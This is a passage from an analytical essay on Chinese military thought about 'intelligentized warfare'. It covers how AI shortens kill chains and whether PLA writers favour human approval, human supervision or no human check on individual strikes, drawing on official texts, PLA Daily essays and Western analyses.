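# Intelligentized warfare in Chinese military thought: faster targeting decisions and the choice between human approval and human supervision

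## Background: kill chains, speed and three positions for the human

Intelligentized warfare is the term China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), uses for war in which artificial intelligence and autonomous machines take part in everything from reconnaissance and planning to strikes. The PLA is the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party and answers to the Party's Central Military Commission. The Washington Times (2026) describes the newspaper Liberation Army News as the commission's mouthpiece. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *PLA Aerospace Power* lists four services (Army, Navy, Air Force and Rocket Force) and four strategic arms, including a new Aerospace Force for military space operations.

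The PLA divides its modernization into three stages. Mechanization gave the force engines, armour, aircraft and ships. Informatization connects those weapons and their commanders through sensors, networks and data links. Intelligentization builds AI and autonomy into every part of the force. The stages overlap in practice. For example, the China Aerospace Studies Institute still describes the PLA's latest restructuring as preparation for "informationized" warfare, the middle stage.

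Much of the interest in the third stage concerns speed. A force that finds and strikes targets faster than its opponent can move them or strike back has an advantage that extra missiles alone do not give. Most of the vocabulary for discussing this, in both China and the United States, comes from two American ideas, the kill chain and the OODA loop.

### The kill chain

A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. The standard example is the attempt to strike a truck that carries a ballistic missile. The truck's crew hides it, drives it into the open, launches and leaves within minutes. Jones and Kinsella (2026) recall in *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’* that Iraqi crews did this with Scud missiles in the Gulf War of 1991, and that by the time American radar had located a launcher, it could be miles away. American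 pilots hit fixed targets well in that war but mostly failed against the launchers.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* sets out six steps. Applied to the launcher, they run as follows.

1. Find: a drone or satellite detects a vehicle that may be a launcher. It may also be a fuel truck.
2. Fix: analysts turn more sensors on the vehicle, confirm what it is and pin down its position closely enough for a weapon. They also estimate how long it will stay exposed, its "window of vulnerability".
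3. Track: sensors follow the vehicle without a gap. If they lose it, the analysts go back to fixing it, and perhaps to finding it.
4. Target: staff choose a weapon, estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby, check the strike against the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, and obtain approval.
5. Engage: a commander confirms that the target is hostile and orders the strike, and the operator of the weapon carries it out.
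6. Assess: sensors examine the result, and if the launcher has survived, staff may recommend a second strike.

Approval comes in the fourth of the six steps, which can be the longest because it includes so many checks. This hardly matters for a bridge or a barracks, since American planners usually work on such targets 72 to 96 hours ahead. For the launcher, the whole sequence may have to fit into minutes. The U.S. Air Force therefore advises staff to run steps in parallel and to settle priorities before any target appears. Commanders may also pass the authority to engage down to aircrews, with criteria that the crew must meet before releasing a weapon. This is pre-delegated authority, which a commander gives in advance, as rules and limits, instead of shot by shot. In the same doctrine, the Air Force warns that a compressed decision cycle leaves less time for coordination and so adds risk,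 including to friendly forces and civilians. Commanders have to weigh that against the risk of letting the launcher fire.

In October 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the Earth's surface. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), "engage" and "assess" were added to the phrase later. War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, credits the working procedure to General John Jumper in the late 1990s. Jumper wanted strikes on newly found targets in "single-digit minutes".

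Part of the delay was technical. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003) describes two training flights in which pilots had to find a target on the ground. Crews who received spoken directions took about ten minutes, while crews with a simple data link took less than one. Approval could take far longer. In the Kosovo war of 1999, more than a dozen allied governments had a vote on possible targets, and each target took an average of 14 days to clear. Software and procedure cannot remove some delays. One general told the magazine that an aircraft 20 minutes from a target launcher will not complete the chain in nine minutes.

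### The OODA loop and decision compression

While the kill chain follows one target through one side's staff, the OODA loop describes a contest between two sides. John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and Air Force colonel, held that each combatant repeatedly observes what is happening, orients (works out what it means), decides and acts. The side that completes the cycle sooner changes the situation while the other is still responding to the old one. The launcher's crew goes through this loop when it notices a drone, guesses the drone's purpose, decides to leave and drives off. The attacker succeeds if it completes its own loop before the crew does.

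According to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, Boyd spoke of "operating inside the OODA loop" by the mid-1970s, but he was still describing a straight sequence of four steps in 1989 and did not need a sketch of the loop until a briefing in the early 1990s. The loop appears in an appendix to *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, the published edition of his briefings. Most military writers who refer to the loop mean the simple version, in which the faster side wins.

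AI could shorten the cycle, mainly by doing the observing and much of the orienting. People would then have less time to plan, review and approve military action, an effect known as decision compression. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, describes targeting cycles that shrink from hours to minutes, or from minutes to seconds, and leave the target little opportunity to adapt. She treats decision-support systems, which recommend targets or plans but do not themselves release weapons, as central to what Chinese strategists mean by intelligentized warfare. On her reading, the PLA wants these systems so that a whole force can orient and act together before its opponent has organized a response, which is a larger aim than faster weapons.

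In the Second World War, Jones and Kinsella write, the path from aerial photographs to a finished target file could take weeks or months. In 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the war with Iran, said of sifting data that AI tools had turned processes of hours or days into seconds. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* treats this as apparent confirmation that American forces had reached a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, but Cooper gave no rate for decisions to strike. A staff that sifts data in seconds may still spend an hour deciding, and its commanders could even have it use the time saved to check more carefully.

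### What happens if the human does nothing?

The usual terms tend to blur three arrangements that differ in whether a person can approve or stop an engagement. With a human in the loop, or approval control, the weapon holds its fire until a person approves the engagement. With a human on the loop, or supervisory control, the weapon fires unless a person who is watching stops it, so doing nothing amounts to consent. With the human out of the loop, no one can approve or stop an individual engagement once someone has activated the weapon.

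Under supervisory control, the supervisor has a veto window, the time in which to stop an engagement before the machine carries it out. A supervisor who runs out of time has in effect allowed the strike, whether or not the target was real. When human approval is required, running out of time instead means losing the target.

In existing weapons, the difference between human approval and human supervision can be small. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives several examples, most of them guns or missiles that defend a base, ship or town against incoming fire. Israel's Iron Dome recommends a response to a rocket within a split second, and an operator must give the command to fire almost at once. This is approval control, but the operator has hardly any time to decide. Accounts of the American C-RAM gun, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, differ. According to a U.S. Army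 publication, a human operator certifies each target, while the robotics writer Peter W. Singer describes an operator who has only a veto and half a second to use it. Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the operator who monitored Germany's Mantis could also override it. South Korea's SGR-1 border sentry waited for a human command before firing, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode. Switching to such a mode moves a weapon from one category to another, and an outside observer could not detect the change.

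### Where the terms come from

The "loop" in "human in the loop" comes from control engineering and is older than Boyd's. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds it in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Many people now take the phrase to refer to the OODA loop, an understandable confusion because American planners themselves combined the two ideas. In a 2009 plan for uncrewed aircraft, the U.S. Air Force expected machines to complete the OODA loop in microseconds or nanoseconds by 2047. Humans would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions, with the power to override the machine at any moment. The planners left political and military leaders to decide whether a machine should make lethal decisions at all.

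The three-part scheme reached a wider public through arms control. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic set it out in the report that contains the examples above, and called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Their definition of fully autonomous weapons included those supervised so little that the human was effectively out of the loop. Lawyers took up the argument within months, including Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) in *Out of the Loop*.

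The US Department of Defense uses "human-supervised" for weapons with a human on the loop. Its "semi-autonomous" weapons correspond to those with a human in the loop, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out. No American rule requires a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, though officials often cite one. Some commanders have openly argued for having a human on the loop instead. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who was responsible for the air defence of North America, told a Senate committee in 2020 that the armed forces had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop to act "at the speed of relevance".

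DiNapoli, a U.S. Army lawyer, would drop the "loop" vocabulary altogether. He objects that a person's position depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, but on it if the loop is keeping a distance from the car ahead. Asking what happens if the human does nothing removes some of this ambiguity, provided one also names the action, such as steering or braking. His other objection is harder to answer. The categories identify who has to act but not whether that person understands anything about the decision, so someone who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else, counts as a human in the loop.

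### Mixed systems and decision support

One system can give the human different positions at different steps of the kill chain, so saying that a human is "in the loop" is incomplete unless the step is named. The SGR-1 searched for intruders on its own but, in its normal mode, needed approval to shoot. A force hunting the missile launcher might let software find, fix and track it without approval, require an officer's approval in the target step, and then fire a missile that steers itself. In 2009, U.S. Air Force planners wanted commanders to set the level of autonomy by type of mission, and in some cases by phase of a mission.

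Decision-support systems are also hard to fit into these categories. Suppose a program ranks forty possible launchers, an officer approves the top five and crews fire on them. The program is not an autonomous weapon, because nothing fires without the officer's approval, but the officer's choice depends on what the program displays. Watson argues that algorithms increasingly determine which information is visible and which targets come first, even where formal authority has not changed. Jones and Kinsella fear that people will rubber-stamp the machine's work. American commanders quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* distinguish between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. The distinction is sound when applied to authority, but an approver and a supervisor would face much the same difficulty if each had only four seconds to decide.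 Both are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

When finding and identifying a launcher took hours, the minute an officer spent deciding whether to approve a strike added little to the total time. Once machines find and identify the launcher in seconds, that minute is most of the delay before firing. A commander who wants to go faster will look for ways to shorten the decision, give approval in advance, or replace approval with a veto.

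Outsiders have to piece together how the PLA is handling this from uneven material. Official texts and diplomatic statements show what Beijing is willing to endorse publicly. Chinese theorists write more freely, but they do not issue orders, and engineers mostly report simulations whose conditions they chose themselves. Purchasing records are closer to evidence of practice. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. A request is good evidence that some unit wanted a system, but not that the system works. Experiments on how people supervise machines apply to Chinese operators only by analogy. Combat records also apply only by analogy, because the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979.

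## What official Chinese texts say about intelligentization

The Chinese term for intelligentization, 智能化 (*zhinenghua*), joins the word for intelligence to a suffix that works much like "-ization" in English. Some translators write "intelligentized" and others "intelligent", so "intelligentized military" and "intelligent military" usually mean the same thing.

Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, defines intelligentization broadly as the use of AI and other advanced technologies for defence, and judges that Chinese definitions "remain purposefully vague". Other analysts include robotics, biotechnology, hypersonic weapons and big data. Under such a broad definition, a missile and a logistics database can both count as progress. This suits a large bureaucracy because every service can fit its own projects under the heading and no one has to admit to missing a goal. The PLA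 may also not have settled on a definition yet. In either case, readers cannot tell from the term alone whether an intelligentized weapon needs human approval before it fires.

*The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), by the American research organization CNA, seeks a working definition of intelligentized warfare in 52 Chinese media articles published between October 2017 and December 2020. It concludes that the PLA imagines a future battlefield dominated by AI and autonomy. Militaries that share this expectation could still have quite different rules about who approves a strike.

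### Which texts carry the most authority

Chinese publications on the subject run from Xi Jinping's speeches to articles by individual engineers, and foreign accounts sometimes quote them as if they had equal standing. From most to least authoritative, the main kinds are:

1. A leader's speech. Xi heads both the Party and the Central Military Commission, so a phrase in his report to a Party congress sets a priority for the whole force. On this subject he seldom goes beyond a sentence.
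2. A defence white paper. The government uses it to explain its defence policy, and foreign governments are among the intended readers.
3. A teaching text. Staff at a military university write it for officers on their way to senior command.
4. An essay in a military newspaper. The editors are unlikely to print anything that contradicts the Party's line, but the author makes the argument and commits no one else to it.
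5. A journal article. The author writes for other specialists and can go into technical problems, but has no power to set policy.

Five-year plans and official summaries of Politburo meetings belong near the top, although a summary contains only what the Party chose to release.

Bresnick read 130 journal articles from 2020 to 2022, which rank at the bottom of this list, and does not claim that their authors influence the PLA. Even authors who work for the PLA may not know about its newest systems or may not be free to discuss them, and censorship may have removed some views. The articles do not bind the PLA as Xi's statements do, but they are useful because they contain detail that the higher-ranking texts lack. An article may describe a system precisely, whereas Xi's statements are broad enough to fit almost any programme.

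### The official phrases, 2015 to 2026

The idea was circulating before Xi endorsed it. Elsa Kania's *数字化* ("Digitalization"), published in The Strategy Bridge in June 2017, describes its early history. In 2015, Major General Wang Kebin, a former head of the PLA's informatization department, divided China's "information revolution" into digitalization, networking and intelligentization. In the spring of 2016 the computer program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and Chinese officers held workshops on what the match meant for military command. That August the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department published an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, calling for AI to help make command and decision-making "intelligentized". The department was referring to work at headquarters, where staff do most of the orienting and deciding in Boyd's loop, and not to weapons that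 choose their own targets.

Xi took up intelligentization in his report to the 19th Party Congress on 18 October 2017. China Daily (2017) reported that the Party would "speed up development of intelligent military" and improve joint operations "based on network information system". Xi wanted the modernization of the armed forces to be basically complete by 2035. He also asked the PLA to achieve basic mechanization and make progress on informatization by 2020, so he was calling for faster work on the third stage, intelligentization, before the first two were finished.

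The Chinese government's 2015 defence white paper listed "intelligent" among trends in weaponry, alongside "stealthy" and "unmanned". The July 2019 white paper applied the idea to war itself. In the translation used in the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"*, it described war as evolving faster towards its informatized form and intelligentized warfare as "on the horizon". NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, took that phrase as a hint that Beijing had recognized a new form of war.

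In October 2020 the Party's Central Committee combined the three stages in one formula, which then went into the 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025. Bresnick translates it as "accelerate integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization". This means the PLA should work on all three at once, for example by adding AI to older ships and aircraft instead of waiting for a new generation. A new plan now covers 2026 to 2030, so the formula is evidence of what Beijing wanted in the first half of the decade. Xi's remarks of July 2026 are a better guide to its current priorities.

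At the 20th Party Congress in October 2022, Xi called on the PLA to "accelerate the development of unmanned intelligent combat forces". This was more specific than anything in the 2017 report because it named a type of force to build. The newspaper *People's Navy* ran a series of articles explaining the instruction to naval personnel. One of them, *Dominating the Battlefield* (Zhao and Su, 2024), begins with Xi's sentence and then discusses the role of drones in recent local wars. The navy must follow Xi's priority, but the lessons drawn from other countries' wars are Zhao and Su's own views.

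The latest of these statements dates from 30 July 2026, when Xi presided over a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body of about two dozen people. Sun Zheng, from the strategic planning office of the Central Military Commission, lectured on modernizing the armed forces. According to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), Xi then called for "enhancing military application of unmanned intelligent technologies". He also called for further work on the network information system to "gradually establish an intelligent military system".

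Xi had already tied intelligent forces to the same network in 2017. The network matters to the kill chain because a drone's sighting is of little use until it reaches a person or machine that can act on it. The word "gradually" suggests that Xi still regarded the system as unfinished nearly nine years after he first asked for it. He also called for "rigorous combat-oriented test and evaluation", an area in which Chinese specialists had already found the PLA weak, according to Bresnick. The supervision mentioned in the official summary is oversight of major projects as part of a campaign against corruption, not supervision of weapons.

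### *Science of Military Strategy* and the meaning of "doctrine"

The fullest official treatment of intelligentization is in the revised *Science of Military Strategy*, a 452-page textbook on planning and conducting war. China's National Defense University, which trains commanders at the level of senior colonel and above, issued it in August 2020. The Academy of Military Sciences has published its own books under the same title, so a citation needs both the publisher and the year. Joel Wuthnow, a researcher at the US National Defense University, compared the revision with the 2017 edition in *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*, published in China Brief.

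According to its postscript, the book had to be revised because warfare was shifting from informatization to intelligentization. A new section on the characteristics of current wars says that "intelligentized features of informationized local wars are becoming steadily more apparent". Most of the chapters on the individual services now list intelligentization among the requirements for new capabilities. The navy chapter, which in 2017 dealt with mechanized and informatized systems, now calls for research into "intelligentized equipment", and a new chapter on logistics includes unmanned and intelligentized support. The book also now describes the basic form of operations as "multi-domain integrated joint operations" rather than "integrated joint operations", meaning close coordination across land, sea, air, space, cyberspace, the electromagnetic spectrum and the human mind.

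Wuthnow describes the Chinese textbook as doctrinal teaching material but says that it is not doctrine "per se". In the United States, "doctrine" normally means official guidance on how forces should fight, much of it public, such as the U.S. Air Force's targeting publication. The textbook's authors probably had access to the military strategic guidelines, China's formal military strategy, which the Central Military Commission has not made public in recent years. A change in the textbook may therefore reflect a change in the guidelines, but officers are not under orders to follow the textbook.

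Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, reads the same book much more strongly, as a "decisive doctrinal turn" that makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. The passage on "intelligentized features" fits this reading poorly, because it is still about *informationized* local wars and treats intelligentization as a growing feature of them. Mayer is right about the direction, since the book's postscript announces a shift from informationized to intelligentized warfare, but "codifying" is too strong a word for what a textbook can do.

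A strategy textbook is also unlikely to contain a rule on who approves a strike. Such a rule would belong in texts on campaigns and tactics, and the public ones are old. When Wuthnow wrote in 2021, the latest edition of the National Defense University's *Science of Campaigns* dated from 2006, a decade before AlphaGo's victory. The Central Military Commission issued a new outline for joint operations in November 2020, which is more likely to contain rules on delegating authority, but neither the outline nor the combat regulations that go with it are public.

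### Chai Shan's clusters of uncrewed aircraft

Some newspaper essays come closer to describing how an intelligentized force would fight. In September 2025 Liberation Army News published "How Will the Form of Air Warfare Change in the Future?" by Chai Shan, who had written before about control of the air. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a U.S. Air Force think tank, translated the essay and described it as having "the imprimatur of orthodoxy". The Washington Times called it an "internal Chinese military report", although its own article names the newspaper that published the essay. Publication in Liberation Army News means that the essay is an acceptable opinion within the PLA, not that the PLA has adopted it as a plan.

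Chai expects air warfare to become intelligentized "ultimately and inevitably". Uncrewed combat aircraft would lead clusters of weapons and equipment, adapting to events and coordinating with one another, while AI systems for decision-making and management would control the whole force. Chai also describes a nearer stage, in which crewed aircraft fly with formations of drones that serve as extra sensors and add to the crewed aircraft's weapons. Stealth aircraft with long-range missiles would spread out over a wide area as "operational endpoints" of a network and take part in every step of the kill chain, from reconnaissance and search to strike and assessment. Because many aircraft could contribute to each step, the network also resembles a kill web, which has several routes to the same target, so losing one aircraft does not stop the strike.

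Chai describes how the machines in a cluster divide the work among themselves under AI "control", but leaves the human's part undefined. The software might assign search areas, keep the aircraft apart and decide which one is best placed to shoot, while an officer still approves each shot. It might also release the weapons itself, with or without a supervisor who could stop it. Chai's description fits all three arrangements, so "control" by AI does not necessarily mean taking the human out of the loop.

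Chai also wants Chinese forces to attack the enemy's AI with deepfakes, "algorithmic fog" and computer viruses until the enemy can no longer understand the battle. An opponent could try the same against a Chinese cluster. If the cluster's sensors misidentified a decoy or an airliner as a bomber, a person with time to check other sources might notice the error, but a supervisor with only a few seconds to veto the strike would probably be relying on the same false data as the machine. The attacks Chai forecasts are therefore a reason to keep some human checking, even if it slows decisions.

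### Is there a published rule on human control?

No known published PLA text states whether a person must approve each strike or whether supervision is enough. Xi's calls for an intelligent military and unmanned combat forces concern what the PLA should build. The 2019 white paper makes a forecast about war, and the five-year plan sets a direction for modernization. Xinhua's account of the July 2026 session does not mention human control of strikes. In 2024, Bresnick found that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare or on exactly how AI fits into them. Beijing has addressed human control in diplomatic papers, but it wrote them for other governments, not as orders to its officers.

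According to Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, Chinese writers on intelligentized warfare assume that "human-machine collaborative decision making" will become normal, with AI and human officers each making up for what the other lacks. This is the nearest thing to a common position in the wider Chinese debate. The phrase covers an officer who studies an AI's proposal for ten minutes before approving it and, arguably, one who watches forty engagements on a screen and can cancel any of them.

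Mayer argues that Beijing's willingness to deploy AI without the ethical and legal restrictions of liberal democracies may let it field some systems earlier. The published texts cannot confirm this, because a military with strict but secret rules would publish as little about them as a military with none. The United States does not require a human in the loop either, but the Pentagon has published its directive on autonomous weapons, so outsiders can read and criticize it, which they cannot do with a Chinese equivalent, if one exists.

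Xi's demand in July 2026 for the Party's "absolute leadership over the armed forces" concerns loyalty and does not guarantee that people will keep control of weapons. Kania's account of the PLA's command culture shows why loyalty could favour either human approval or human supervision. In 2017 she described senior commanders who were reluctant to delegate and who sometimes bypassed several levels of command to direct small units themselves. Such a commander might insist on approving strikes personally, which would be slow and would fail if the enemy jammed the link to headquarters. But a commander who distrusts junior officers might prefer a machine that applies rules fixed in advance at headquarters. No person would then approve each strike, but the commander could still describe the result as tighter control from the top.

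## What PLA theorists write about the human role

On 12 November 2026, the newspaper PLA Daily published an essay by Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng on how combat systems become intelligentized. They expect people to begin "in the loop" (人在环内), approving actions level by level, and then to move "on the loop" (人在环上), where they supervise and intervene. Eventually people may move "out of the loop" (人在环外) and leave the system to adapt on its own. These phrases are common in PLA Daily, but Sheng, Liang and Song also explain how the change would work.

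Speed is one of the main reasons Sheng, Liang and Song give for changing the human role. In a conventional force, reports go up to a central headquarters and orders come back down level by level, which they think is too slow for intelligentized war. They want commanders to do more of their work earlier, by designing rules for when units may engage, how far each unit's authority extends and how units coordinate. Within these rules, a large number of "micro decision centres" (微决策中心) would sense, judge, decide and act on their own, all at the same time. Sheng, Liang and Song do not define these centres, which could be drones, the computers of missile batteries or small crewed posts. They expect such a force to be faster and also harder to paralyse, because it would not depend on one headquarters. The human would change from an operator into a "rule designer and final arbiter".

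### Authority given in advance

Pre-delegated authority is much older than AI, and commanders already give it to aircrews. Under the scheme of Sheng, Liang and Song, commanders would give much of this authority to software, and could give it to a great many recipients.

Before sending a group of drones to hunt missile launchers, headquarters would have to write rules for the attack. It might allow the drones to attack any vehicle they classify as a launcher with at least 95 per cent confidence, inside a marked area, between 02:00 and 06:00. It might also limit them to four missiles and require them to stay 500 metres away from any village. These rules determine in advance whom the drones may kill. Officers can spend days on them, consult lawyers and run simulations, which is impossible in the last four seconds before a shot. But the officers have to foresee what the drones will meet. If the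 rules do not mention an ambulance parked beside a launcher, nothing in them would make the drones hold fire, whereas a lieutenant with the same written order might hesitate.

Pre-delegation means that a person decides in advance, but it doesn't determine whether anyone can intervene later. Headquarters could have an officer watch the drones and veto attacks, which would be human supervision. It could also send the drones beyond radio range, which would leave the human out of the loop. The rules set in advance could be identical in both cases, so an outsider who obtained a copy might still not know which arrangement the PLA was using.

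Some American writers also want people to decide earlier. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, Annett and Giordano (2026) reject the usual assurance that no machine will use lethal force without human approval. They argue that by the time an AI prompts someone to approve or veto a particular strike, it is far too late.

By 2019, some PLA writers held that command can be "built-in" to the design of systems and to campaign plans before a war starts (Dahm, 2020, *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*). Dahm traces this belief to a Marxist-Leninist view of war as a scientific process whose outcomes planners can calculate. Writers in PLA Daily were also discussing "autonomous dormant assault warfare", in which uncrewed weapons wait near important targets until someone activates them. The rules such a weapon follows may become less suited to the situation the longer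 it waits.

Sheng, Liang and Song also want combat systems to keep learning, "offline" in peacetime and "online" during a war, which creates a related problem. The officers who approved the 95 per cent threshold would have tested it with one version of the classifier. If, after three days of fighting, the drones had relearned what a launcher looks like, different vehicles could meet the threshold even though no one had changed the rules.

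### Stages and safeguards

Sheng, Liang and Song divide the transition into three stages:

1. Enhancement: the force keeps its structure and adds AI to individual tasks. This produces data, tests the technology and builds trust between people and machines.
2. Reconstruction: once AI is in wide enough use, the force reorganizes around it, with fewer layers of command and "partial autonomy".
3. Autonomous evolution: the system senses, decides, coordinates and improves itself.

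They do not date the stages, place the PLA in any of them, or match them to the three positions of the human, although partial autonomy would fit supervision well. They argue that a more autonomous system needs more human rules, supervision and intervention, and they deny that the last stage simply means removing people.

Some PLA theorists worry that because AI is a "black box", people may not notice a misjudgement in time, find the cause of a failure or agree on who was responsible. They want the PLA to test a system's stability before using it and to make its reasoning traceable. They would also place human review points (人工审核节点) in the chain of decisions and have the system automatically hand the matter to a person when its confidence is low.

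These precautions are sensible, but they do not settle who approves a strike. A review point could come before every shot, which would be human approval, or only once, when headquarters loads the rules. The precautions also do not specify what the machine does if the person fails to answer. If it waits, the force loses some of its speed, but if it fires after a set time, such as ten seconds, the person has only a veto.

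Sending only low-confidence identifications to an officer also misses some errors, because the machine can be wrong with high confidence. In the launcher hunt, a fuel truck under netting might score 70 per cent and go to an officer, while a well-made decoy might score 98 per cent and be struck without any officer seeing it. Sheng, Liang and Song recognize that an enemy can mislead sensors and poison data, and that one node's failure can spread quickly through a network of machines. Their remedies include a monitoring system that finds and isolates faults, but that system would also run on AI.

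Calling a human the "final arbiter" is hard to reconcile with keeping that human out of the loop. Such a person could still write the rules beforehand, end the operation or answer for the result, but could not stop an individual strike on a vehicle that the drones had wrongly identified.

### Which decisions should people keep?

Chinese officers were arguing about the human role well before 2026, often in terms of levels of command. Iida summarizes an April 2019 PLA Daily essay in which Yuan Yun, Gao Dongming and Zhang Yujun of the Academy of Military Sciences divide decisions as follows.

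| Level | Decisions | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Selecting targets, permitting attacks | AI in air, missile and network defence, and increasingly elsewhere |
| Campaign | Planning operations, assigning tasks, allocating resources | Humans, with part of the authority passing to AI |
| Strategic | Starting and ending combat, using weapons that cause mass casualties | Humans, with AI as an aid |

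Permission to attack is a tactical decision in this scheme, so it would be among the first decisions that people hand over to AI. Yuan, Gao and Zhang still want humans to keep the final say over strategy, however good AI becomes. A Chinese officer can therefore sincerely insist that humans remain in command while wanting software to approve individual strikes.

Their exceptions could reduce the difference considerably. They want direct human command even at the tactical level when a case is politically sensitive, has a special objective or arises in a complex environment. In a war over Taiwan, a strike on a ship in a crowded strait might qualify on all three grounds. How much the PLA delegated would depend on how broadly it interpreted these exceptions.

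CNA surveyed 52 articles, three-quarters of them from PLA-affiliated outlets, and found the writers divided over the human role. Most wanted humans in command, especially of strategy, with limited control of machines at the tactical level. Two of them would have people choose targets, assign missions and define success, and then have AI-enabled weapons scout, strike and assess the damage. A stricter writer wanted commanders at every level to make decisions and issue combat orders personally, and called total machine autonomy "a disaster for the whole human race". A minority expected machines to replace people altogether because war would become too fast and complex.

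These camps overlap. CNA cites a 2019 essay by Chai Shan both for the view that humans remain the decisive factor in war and for the apparently opposite view that AI will run the OODA loop so quickly that it replaces them. The views are compatible if people decide the war's aims and methods and machines do the shooting, but the overlap makes it hard to count supporters on each side.

Wang Ronghui, of the PLA's academy for armoured forces, made a firmer case for human initiative in 2019. Wang argued that machines cannot surpass human creativity or flexibility, so people stay at the core of the OODA loop as the "arbiters, designers and commanders of warfare", in Iida's translation. Sheng, Liang and Song also make the human a designer and an arbiter, but they have the human work mostly through rules while machines go through the loop. *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?*, published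 in January 2026 by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research institute, presents Wang's view as one side of a continuing debate.

Li Minghai, of China's National Defense University, goes furthest in favor of machine autonomy. Iida reports that Li expects neural networks eventually to make strategic decisions with no human involvement. Yuan, Gao and Zhang would forbid this. Iida also lists several terms that Chinese writers used for "human-machine collaborative decision making" and takes the variety as a sign that no consensus existed.

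### The argument from speed

A contributor to PLA Daily (2021) lists how long one full OODA cycle took in successive wars: about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. In the fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, armed drones made finding and striking a target almost simultaneous. The contributor concludes that decisions based on a commander's experience alone now look slow.

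The figures cannot all measure the same thing. Allied governments reviewed many of the targets in the Kosovo war, so a three-hour cycle probably excludes that approval or describes something else. An armed drone saves the time needed to pass a target from one unit to another, but its crew may still deliberate for an hour. The figures are better evidence that sensors and data links improved than that people decided faster.

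He Yang, Xu Kun and Liu Xueyong applied the same reasoning to attacks on enemy headquarters in PLA Daily on 28 July 2026, two days before Xi discussed an "intelligent military system" with the Politburo. They complain that a conventional strike requires several human decisions between confirming a target and releasing weapons, which gives the enemy time to move or set up decoys. If algorithms assigned targets and planned fire, they write, decisions would go from "serial approval" to "parallel flow". As soon as software identified a headquarters, it could simultaneously choose weapons, plan routes and work out how to get past the defences.

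Running steps in parallel could mean only that staff prepare a strike while an officer decides whether to approve it. American planners also do this without removing approval. But He, Xu and Liu describe no human check before the weapons are released, and they plainly regard human decision points as a source of delay. They also admit that identification would be probabilistic. The software would combine radio traffic, heat, power emissions and the rhythm of a staff's decisions to find the most likely answer. The force could change a strike after launch, but He, Xu and Liu want this in order to follow a moving headquarters, not to call off a mistaken strike.

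A contributor to PLA Daily (2020) warned that human supervision might weaken greatly or even disappear, from tactics up to strategy. On a fully automated battlefield, AI would quickly pick out targets ranging from missile silos to aircraft carriers, leaving the other side so little time to respond that both sides would be tempted to strike first. The contributor compares the competition to a prisoner's dilemma in which each great power can see that the systems are unreliable, but none dares to fall behind. Officers who understand the danger may therefore still support the programme. According to Chinascope, a People's Daily article in January 2026 again called for redesigning command to make it faster.

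### How much newspaper essays can show

In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched about 57,000 PLA Daily articles on AI, command or Party control from January 2018 to June 2026. The number that gave a human commander final authority or responsibility rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. In Lim's view, the newspaper insists on human command more often as it writes more about intelligentized warfare.

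Much of the increase reflects growth in the number of articles about AI, which rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years. The share that affirmed human authority rose only from about 5 to 6 per cent. Lim also counted articles by key phrases, including "human-in-the-loop" and statements that humans bear final responsibility. Sheng, Liang and Song published too late to be counted, but they foresee a human outside the loop and still use "final arbiter", the kind of phrase such a search is meant to find. The count is therefore good evidence that the newspaper's writers keep promising human authority, but much weaker evidence that they mean human approval of each strike.

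The essays show which opinions the PLA lets its officers publish. In November 2026, it let them write about the prospect of human supervision and the possibility of having no human in the loop. But the essays are not orders, and they do not show whether a missile battery's software is set to wait for approval. To learn that, an outsider would need to see the regulations or the software settings, or hear from a witness.

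It is harder to tell which way the debate is moving. Yuan, Gao and Zhang already wanted to give machines authority over some attacks in 2019, so the November 2026 essay does not prove that views have changed recently. The essay goes further mainly by extending rule-based decisions to the whole combat system. Such comparisons will also be harder to check in future. Tang reports in *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal* that PLA Daily closed its pre-2026 pages to general readers in May 2026.

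### Does the PLA overrate AI?

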